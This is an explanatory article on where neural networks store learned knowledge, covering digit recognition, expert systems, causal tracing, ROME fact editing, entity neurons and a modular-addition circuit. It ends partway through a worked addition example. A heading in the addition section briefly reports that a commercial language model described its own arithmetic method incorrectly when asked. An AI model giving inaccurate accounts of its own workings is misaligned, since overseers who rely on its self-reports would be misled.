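# Where learned knowledge resides in neural networks and what this means for human understanding

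## How a trained network comes to hold what nobody wrote into it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many simple calculations. These calculations use numbers called weights or parameters, which start out random. An automatic process called training then adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Most of today's well-known AI systems work this way. Language models, for instance, learn to predict the next piece of text, and their makers usually train them further to act as assistants.

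People write the program that adjusts a network's weights, but they don't write the weights themselves. OpenAI writes of its own models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." A trained network can therefore do things its makers never specified and often cannot explain. Engineers and philosophers have long asked where that ability resides and whether people can access it, and judges now face the question too.

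### A network that reads digits

Recognising handwritten digits is the usual first exercise in neural networks. The chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, does it in 74 lines of code. Writing rules for the task by hand is hard. A 9 has a loop at the top and a stroke at the bottom right, but some people leave the loop open or slant the stroke, and the rule soon needs too many exceptions to be workable. A crude rule that guesses the digit from how dark the picture is overall gets 22.25% of the test pictures right, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

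The network starts from a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 grey values between 0 and 1. Each value goes to all of 100 "hidden" units (the word means only that they are neither input nor output), and each hidden unit passes its result to ten output units, one per digit. Every connection carries a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number $x_j$ by the weight $w_j$ on its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own called a bias, $b$, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

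$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The result, $a$, is the unit's activation. The network computes new activations for each picture, but its weights stay fixed while it is in use. Its answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest activation. The network has 78,400 weights going into the hidden units, 1,000 coming out of them and 110 biases, for a total of 79,510 adjustable numbers. People usually call all of these "weights".

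Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The examples come from MNIST, a public collection of scanned digits with the correct answers attached. For a picture of a 6, the desired output $y$ is 1 on the unit for 6 and 0 on the other nine. The loss (the textbook says "cost") is half the average squared distance between the desired and the actual outputs over all $n$ training pictures:

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \lVert y(x) - a(x)\rVert^2$$

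Counting mistakes would seem more natural. The trouble is that a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the count where it was, which gives no hint about which way to move. The squared distance shifts smoothly, so calculus can supply a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight the opposite way,

$$w \rightarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

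where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Working out the slopes over the whole collection for every step would be slow, so the program estimates them from ten randomly chosen pictures at a time. With 50,000 training pictures, one pass takes 5,000 steps, and thirty passes take 150,000. Creating and training the network then comes down to two lines:

```
net = Network([784, 100, 10])
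net.SGD(training_data, 30, 10, 3.0)
```

The best of three such runs correctly identified 96.59% of 10,000 test pictures, all written by people whose handwriting was not in the training set. The 74 lines contain no description of a loop, a stroke or a 9.

### The same code, different pictures

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), researchers at the clothing retailer Zalando, released *Fashion-MNIST*, 70,000 small pictures of clothes in exactly the same format as the digits, also with ten classes. The collection makes it easy to see what the program does and doesn't contribute, because a programmer can switch from digits to clothes by changing only the web address from which the code fetches its data. The researchers ran many standard classifiers on both collections. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units scored about 97% on digits and 87.1% on clothes.

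So the same program produces one network that distinguishes a 4 from a 9 and another that distinguishes a sneaker from an ankle boot. The tenth output unit stands for the digit 9 in the first network and for ankle boots in the second, but the code doesn't specify either meaning. Because the code is the same, the difference between the networks must be in their weights.

The weights hold the difference between the networks, but they can't recognize digits alone, because a list of 79,510 numbers does nothing until a program puts each one on the right connection. There is also no single correct list. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same digits end with different weights and slightly different scores. "It's in the weights" describes what the whole set does when the program runs it, and doesn't mean that anyone could look up the knowledge in a particular entry.

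"Knowledge" here means information in a system that the system uses to get things right. The digit network has knowledge in this sense, since it would do no better than guessing if random weights replaced the trained ones. This use of the word is disputed, because many philosophers reserve "knowledge" for someone who believes a thing and has grounds for it, and a network that sorts digits has no obvious beliefs. The broader sense is enough for asking where the information is and where it came from.

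The training data came from people. MNIST's training digits were handwritten by 250 people, half of them US Census Bureau employees and half high-school students. Zalando's in-house fashion experts assigned the clothing labels by hand, and a separate team reviewed them. None of these people wrote a weight, but gradient descent would have had nothing to fit without their handwriting and labels.

### Rules drawn out by interview

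An older way to put knowledge into a machine was to get it from a human specialist. In the 1970s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from a specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, an expert system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. All of PUFF's knowledge of the subject was in 55 rules. One of them is roughly that if the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed, gas exchange in the lungs is at least mildly impaired, and two measures of lung volume are well above the predicted values, then the evidence strongly suggests emphysema, with a certainty of 0.9.

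Engineers got PUFF's rules, which no textbook contained, from one lung physiologist, using 100 selected cases and less than 50 hours of the expert's time. On 150 new cases, PUFF's conclusions matched a human expert's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly the engineers defined a match.

The knowledge in a rule-based system is in its rules, and a doctor who disagrees with one can find it, challenge it and have an engineer change it. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the infectious-disease program MYCIN, gives transparency as a key aim, because people who had never seen the code had to be able to criticise the system. It also describes the slow work of developing the rules. The expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases, the two of them discussed whatever had broken, the expert tried new cases, and they repeated the cycle. The MYCIN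 team counted this slowness among the main problems in building such a system.

Part of the slowness came from the experts, who could not say everything they knew. Feigenbaum noticed that much of a specialist's knowledge stays private even when the specialist is willing to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point long before, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* that "We can know more than we can tell." An earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), gives everyday examples. A cyclist keeps upright without being able to say how, and may even have the wrong idea of it. Most people can pick out a familiar face, but any description they gave would fit many strangers. Medical students have to learn at the bedside what the textbook's list of symptoms leaves out.

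Knowledge of this kind, which guides what its holder does though the holder cannot fully state it, is tacit. Explicit knowledge is the kind that a person can read, in words, rules or formulas. (Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" in narrower senses, Martin Davies among them.)

Polanyi held that knowing how to ride a bicycle is separate from being able to explain it, even if science later finds out how cyclists balance, because the cyclist could already ride before the study but could not explain how. Feigenbaum was more hopeful, at least about experts, and thought that patient questioning over many particular cases would bring out their private knowledge. PUFF supports his view for a narrow field where instruments had already turned the patient into a row of measurements. An interviewer has much less to work with when the skill is reading digits. Nearly everyone is an expert at it, but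 when asked how they do it, they give descriptions like the loop at the top of the 9.

### Knowledge in the connections

In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists, the connectionists, proposed models that did without explicit rules. The knowledge stored in these models consisted of the strengths of the connections between simple units. Learning meant finding strengths that made the network behave as if it were following rules, even though no rules were stored in it.

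A toy example from that literature has four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell, with a weight on each of the 16 connections between them. One set of 16 weights turns the sight of a rose into the smell of a rose, and a different set does the same for a steak. When the two sets are added together, number by number, the combined weights still give the right smell for either sight, with no extra machinery and no stored copy of either smell. Half of the 16 sums are zero, and each of the others helps produce both smells, so the weights can't be divided into some for the rose and others for the steak.

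The two sight patterns don't interfere with each other because they are uncorrelated. The example's simple learning rule does let overlapping patterns interfere, so connectionists devised better rules to handle them. Even this small example shows why a trained network is hard to interpret. An item of knowledge can be spread over many weights, each of which may also help store many other items.

### A complete description that explains little

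By the late 2010s, networks had grown to millions of weights. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students follow those lines without much trouble. After training, researchers have every weight and can compute every activation. Yet even with this "complete description of the network and its computations", nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

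Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to how little this knowledge can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found anything so short for the board game Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books. Object recognition is even harder to compress, because it depends on many facts that follow from no principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. A network that performs well has to store many such facts, and a summary short enough for a person to hold in mind would omit most of them and perform badly. Lillicrap and Kording note that even the small networks that read MNIST digits do not readily reduce to a form people can read. The digit textbook suggests that some hidden units might detect the separate arcs of a 0, but it presents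 this as a heuristic and warns that the network may not work that way.

The argument seems stronger for the facts a network holds than for the way it uses them. A telephone directory doesn't compress either, yet anyone can explain how to look up a number in one. The argument also rests on a demanding idea of understanding. Lillicrap and Kording lacked a language in which a programmer could write a good object recogniser directly, without training, though they allowed that one might be found some day. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding definition, in which understanding a network means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some practical goal with it, such as better control. Understanding in that sense comes in degrees, and interpretability, the research that tries to explain how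 a network's internals produce its behaviour, can make progress on it piece by piece.

OpenAI's researchers trained small language models in which most weights are held at zero, so that each unit has few connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that a handful of units in these models does each simple task, and that single units often match simple ideas, such as how deeply one list is nested inside another. To test whether the handful was enough to do a task, the researchers fixed every other unit at its average value, and the model did the task as well as before. Deleting the handful ruined its performance.

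This is much closer to reading a network than anything Lillicrap and Kording could point to in 2019. But making the weights sparser reduces capability, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that keeping such models readable remains a challenge beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The old position largely holds for ordinary networks. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

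Polanyi's sentence, "We can know more than we can tell," fits a trained network only in part. A cyclist cannot list the movements that keep the bicycle upright. Anyone with access to a network can print all its weights, but people lack a way to make sense of them.

### What the designers do decide

None of this makes a network an accident. Its designers settle at least four things before training begins:

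- the architecture, which for the digit network means 784 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and ten outputs;
- the objective, here the squared distance between desired and actual outputs;
- the data, here MNIST and its labels;
- the training settings, here a learning rate of 3.0, ten pictures per step and thirty passes.

These choices can determine whether training succeeds. With a learning rate of 0.001 and everything else unchanged, the digit network reaches only 21.42% accuracy after thirty passes. A smaller version with 30 hidden units and a learning rate of 100 never does better than guessing. Designers learn to pick good values partly through experience. Some choices are justified only by trial. For example, ten output units work better than four, although four on-off units would be enough to number the digits, and *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* offers only a plausible guess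 as to why.

Responsibility is harder to assign once such a network is used outside the classroom. Banks use networks of this kind to process cheques. Suppose one reads a 7 as a 1 and a customer loses money. One company, the developer, trained the network, and the bank, its deployer, uses it on other people's cases. Neither wrote a rule that confuses 7s with 1s. Four questions then need answers, for this network and for far larger ones. Where in the system is the knowledge it used? Whose was it before training? Can people come to understand it? Who is responsible for what the network does with it?

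## One fact inside a language model: finding it and changing it

A language model asked to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" will almost certainly produce "Paris". It can do this without looking anything up, so the information must come from its weights. A fact like this is easier to look for than whatever the digit network learned about loops and strokes, because researchers can check that the model has the fact, try to change it, and see what else changes.

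### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The block adds both results to the vector it received. For the token at position $i$, the vector after block $l$ is

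$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the MLP layer. Researchers usually call the blocks "layers" and number them, so "layer 15" means a position in the stack. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a model of this kind. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a memory with many small cells. Leaving out some constants, an MLP layer computes

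$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector. Each hidden unit $i$ has a "key" $k_i$, made of the weights leading into it, and a "value" $v_i$, made of the weights leading out. The layer compares $x$ with every key, and $f$ replaces negative results with zero. The better a unit's key matches $x$, the more of that unit's value the layer adds to the output.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model. For each of the 160 keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military passages ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the top layer to passages about television shows. In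 the upper layers, the values also tended to favour words that came next in the passages that activated their keys, though the match was loose.

A layer's answer usually came from a mixture of values, not from a single pair such as an Eiffel Tower key with a Paris value attached. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys at once. In at least 68% of passages, the word that the layer's output favoured most was not the top word of any value in the layer.

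The key-value description has lasted anyway. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these cells with the output of sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's activations into readable parts, and finds the cells nearly as interpretable.

### Tracing a fact through the model

Finding patterns in what activates a cell doesn't show that the model uses that cell to answer a question. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, devised a test called causal tracing, which damages the model's processing and then repairs it one piece at a time. Their standard example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The test runs the model three times:

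1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first block, so the model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

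If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that mattered. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

and the researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to get a map. The damage can be dramatic. In one trace from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

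Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. They then restored only the MLP contributions, ten neighbouring layers at a time, and recovered up to 6.6 points at that token. Restoring the attention contributions in the same way recovered 1.6 points. Vectors near the end of the sentence also had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

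This led them to propose that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence. Individual traces sometimes differ from this pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name rather than the last.

### Writing in a different fact

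Tracing works on activations rather than weights. To find out whether the weights of an MLP layer hold the fact, Meng and colleagues tried to write a false one into them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second weight matrix of a single MLP layer:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the symbols mean the following:

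- $W$ is the matrix before the edit and $W'$ the matrix after it.
- $k_*$ is the key for the Eiffel Tower. "Key" now means the whole pattern of activations across the layer's hidden units when the model reads the last token of the name, rather than the weights into one unit. Meng and colleagues average this pattern over texts that put different random words before the name.
- $v_*$ is the new value, a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A computer searches for it while the weights stay fixed. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
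- $Wk_*$ is the layer's old output for that key, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change the edit has to make.
- $C = KK^{T}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys of things already in the memory. It records how much those keys overlap, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $T$ turns columns into rows.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. Let $V$ hold the old values, and assume that $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as it can, so that $WK \approx V$. The edit should make $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly while keeping the error $\lVert W'K - V\rVert$ as small as possible. Minimizing the error under that condition gives $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{T}$ for some column $\Lambda$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives $W' - W = \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$, a column times a row, and the condition $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$. A matrix of this form has rank one, which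 gives the method its name.

A toy layer shows why $C$ is there. Suppose it holds two facts, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the Louvre is in Paris. The tower's key is $(1, 0)$ and the Louvre's is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The value for Paris is $(1, 0)$ and the value for Rome is $(0, 1)$. This matrix gives Paris for both keys:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Moving the tower to Rome means changing its output by $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. The obvious way is to add this change along the tower's own key:

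$$W' = W + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tower's output is now $(0, 1)$, as intended. But the Louvre's output has changed from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$, so the layer now associates the Louvre more with Rome than with Paris. The two keys overlap by 0.6 (the sum of the products of their matching entries), so 0.6 of the change to the tower's output also applies to the Louvre's.

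The correction uses both keys:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new direction, $(1, -0.75)$, still has an overlap of 1 with the tower's key, but its overlap with the Louvre's key is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Adding the change along this direction gives

$$W' = W + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.25 \\ 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

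which sends the tower to Rome and leaves the Louvre in Paris. All four numbers in the matrix had to change for one fact to move. The repair is perfect only because there are two keys in two dimensions. With many more keys than dimensions, the formula keeps the total disturbance small but can't remove it.

The edit worked well on real models by the standards of its time. Meng and colleagues tested it on thousands of false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should have kept their old answer, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary further training on the new statement also taught the model the new answer, but the figure for similar subjects dropped to 40.4%.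 After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine", a claim that was not part of the edit.

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes facts that the method could not change without breaking the whole model.

A fact inserted with ROME is in a specific layer because the editor chose that layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the edited layer from the rank-one form of the change. Facts learned in training may be arranged quite differently.

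### Tracing points to one place, editing works in another

Meng and colleagues found that, on average across many facts, tracing effects were strong in the middle layers and edits generalised best there too. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing and editing results also agreed for each fact separately. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine layers, and compared the results.

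Tracing barely helped predict how well edits to GPT-J would work, although an edit should work better where tracing finds a fact if the fact is stored in a particular place. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the tracing signal and the success of the edit was -0.13, so edits did very slightly worse where the signal was stronger. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

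Part of the explanation is that ROME worked well at every layer tested except the last, achieving on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at that last layer, which left little for tracing to help predict. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to assign a fact to a specific location, because an edit can override the fact from layers where tracing finds little sign of it.

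Hase and colleagues also tested whether location matters more for erasing an old fact than for inserting a new one. They erased facts, strengthened them, and edited the model to give the right answer from the noisy input that tracing uses. Across all these variants and several editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 further percentage points of the variation.

They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where the model carries the information during a run, while editing finds where an intervention changes the answer. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer where the fact was not stored. Meng and colleagues had partly anticipated this when they conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, which weakens the idea that a successful edit at a layer shows the original fact was there.

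Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and fairly small models, so the mismatch might be different with other prompts or models. Still, the finding changed how researchers interpret such experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Asma Ghandeharioun, one of Hase's co-authors, says that many things that "seem like they should definitely be true" turn out to be false on a closer look.

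### The rest of the world stays put

ROME's edits work in only one direction. A person who accepted that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also accept, without being told, that Rome had the Eiffel Tower. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* describes an edited model that places the tower right across from St Peter's Basilica, which looks like real understanding of the new location, but when prompted about Rome, the model produced text about the Colosseum instead. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that changing both directions takes two edits.

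Changing the tower's location in the model should also change which country the model places it in and which river it places nearby. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced tests for such related facts and found that prominent editing methods often failed to update them consistently. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

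Ordinary retraining, which adjusts all the weights, can also leave a fact half changed, so the crudeness of editing one matrix may not fully explain these failures. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts about things that don't exist, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on these facts, two sizes from each of four families, and then continued training with new answers in place of the old ones. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they often confirmed both the old and the new.

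Davidson and colleagues point out that the training text never stated that the old answer was wrong. They also found that models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. Having a fact therefore involves at least two abilities, recognising it and producing it, and a change to the weights can alter one without the other. An experiment that tests for the fact with only one kind of question will miss this.

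### Several routes to the same answer

The work described so far examines one layer at a time. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which set of layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. One of its examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

The researchers first find the earliest layer at which the model can stop processing the name. They copy the vectors for "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, so that the vectors no longer change. The path ends at the earliest layer for which the answer is still "German". Next they look for layers that can be skipped. They send Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers and fill the skipped ones with vectors from a sentence about Bill Gates, for which the model would answer "English". If the answer is still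 "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. They make the largest skip that preserves the answer, then search again from there. Finally, they repeat the search, allowing paths that end in later layers, to check for a second path.

They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
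| Average path length, counting the input vectors as a step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most also had another path that was longer and deeper. For about a third of the facts in each model, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

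This could explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If an answer depends on several steps, an edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary step, even if that step doesn't supply the fact.

Hochman and colleagues forced the model to use the second paths, and they say it is unclear whether the model uses them normally. The paths could be leftovers from training that play no part in everyday answers. Where they end also depends on the method. In Llama, the average endpoint moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 when the researchers stopped feeding the skipped layers another person's vectors. And a layer on a path may only convert information into a form that later layers can use. So the experiment is better evidence that recall is spread out than that the stored fact is.

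### Neurons that respond to a name

Another 2026 result seems to support the opposite conclusion. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that represents a person's grandmother. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in language models, counting each hidden unit of an MLP layer as a neuron.

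They chose 200 well-known people, places and other things. For each one, they ran the model on many phrases, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They scored each neuron by the square of its average activation divided by how much the activation varied from phrase to phrase, after adjusting for the neuron's usual level. The highest-scoring neuron, which responded both strongly and steadily, became the candidate cell for that name.

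The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers. For 99% of the names, the candidate neuron was in the first six layers. The researchers then reversed and amplified the neuron's signal to test its effect on recall. When they set Barack Obama's neuron to minus three times its normal activation, the score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

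They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X" (as in "Who is the spouse of X?"), giving X a vector averaged over many names, and switching on one person's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. With the wrong neuron, or with none, the figure was 1.8%. They tuned the strength of the signal separately for each name, which makes the result look better, but the gap is large.

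The procedure usually found the same neuron for misspellings of Obama's name, and it found the Paris neuron when the name was written in other scripts. In the full list of neurons, however, Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Because the procedure reads the model at the last token of the name, some of these neurons may respond to a word as much as to a particular thing.

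Other model families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, passed the switching-on test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Yona and colleagues describe neurons like the Obama neuron as access points to circuits spread through the model, rather than claiming that they contain the facts themselves. This fits with the layer paths, because a model could identify the person at one early neuron and still need several more layers to get from the person to a birthplace or a spouse. Suppressing the neuron is therefore a poor way to delete one fact, because it also impairs the model's recall of everything else about Obama.

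### Building a layer that stores facts

If trained models are this hard to take apart, it may help to build the memory by hand. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, calculated weights for an MLP layer directly from a list of facts. Their starting point is an old recipe called a Hebbian memory, which multiplies each fact's value by its key and adds up the results:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{T}, \qquad Wk_i = v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i)$$

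The second equation gives the layer's output for key $i$. The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from every other fact whose key overlaps with this one, the same effect that pushed the Louvre towards Rome. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an MLP layer is equivalent to a memory of this kind with an added correction for overlaps among the stored examples. The correction uses an inverse matrix, much as ROME uses $C^{-1}$.

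They also show that a layer built along these lines can store $F$ facts with a number of weights proportional to $F \log F$, which is the best possible rate. Earlier models in which individual neurons hold facts don't reach that rate, but measurements suggest that trained language models do. This is a reason to expect facts to share neurons, because reserving a neuron for each fact would waste space if training has to fit many facts into a limited number of weights.

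A layer built to store facts can be easy to edit. Garcia and colleagues trained a small model with a single block on invented text about books and their authors, keeping its fact-storing MLP layer fixed throughout. To change the facts, they trained a replacement layer on the revised list and swapped it in. With 10% of the facts changed, this method scored 0.999 on a measure that combines changing the right facts, leaving the others alone and handling rewording, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best competing editor. Swapping the layer barely worsened the model's other predictions.

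The facts have a known location in this model because the researchers decided in advance that one layer would hold them, and the rest of the model learned to use that layer. Nobody has shown that the same swap would work in a large model trained in the ordinary way, where dozens of layers learned together. Garcia and colleagues say the analysis has yet to be extended to such models.

### What "in the weights" can mean

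Like the digit network's skill, the fact about the Eiffel Tower is in the weights taken as a whole. That doesn't mean the weights contain an entry for the tower that someone could correct or delete.

A language model sometimes has something close to an entry for a fact or subject. A ROME edit changes only one matrix, and suppressing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B removes much of what the model can say about Obama. For most facts learned in training, though, researchers have found several places where an intervention changes the answer, but none that holds only that fact.

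When a model gets something wrong about a person, that person may ask the developer to fix it. The developer can change the weights so that the model answers the original question better. To know whether the error is gone, the developer also has to reword the question, ask it in reverse, ask whether the old answer is true, and check whether the model's answers about similar people have changed.

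## Addition: a procedure that nobody wrote and the model misreports

A network that correctly adds numbers it never saw together in training must have some way of working out the answers, although a language model could in principle store a single sum such as "36 + 59 = 95" the way it stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. Nobody wrote the procedure, so researchers have to recover it from the weights and activations. They have done this almost completely for one very small network and partly for a commercial language model, which described its own method incorrectly when they asked.

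### Adding by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with only one block to add modulo 113. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

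The first weights turn each number $a$ into pairs of values, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. As $a$ runs from 0 to 112, each value rises and falls $k$ times, like a wave. The same pair also gives the position of a point on a circle at angle $wa$, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. The network relies on five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention part and MLP layer combine the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

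$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last weights then score every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when $c$ is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from its five frequencies and outputs the $c$ with the highest total.

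A clock with five hours is small enough to work by hand. Take 3 + 4, which is 7, or 2 modulo 5. With $k = 1$, each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Their cosines are -0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are -0.59 and -0.95. The first identity gives $(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$ and the second gives 0.59. Those are the coordinates of 144 degrees, which is where 2 sits. The readout then gives these scores:

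| Candidate answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from $k=1$ | -0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | -0.81 |
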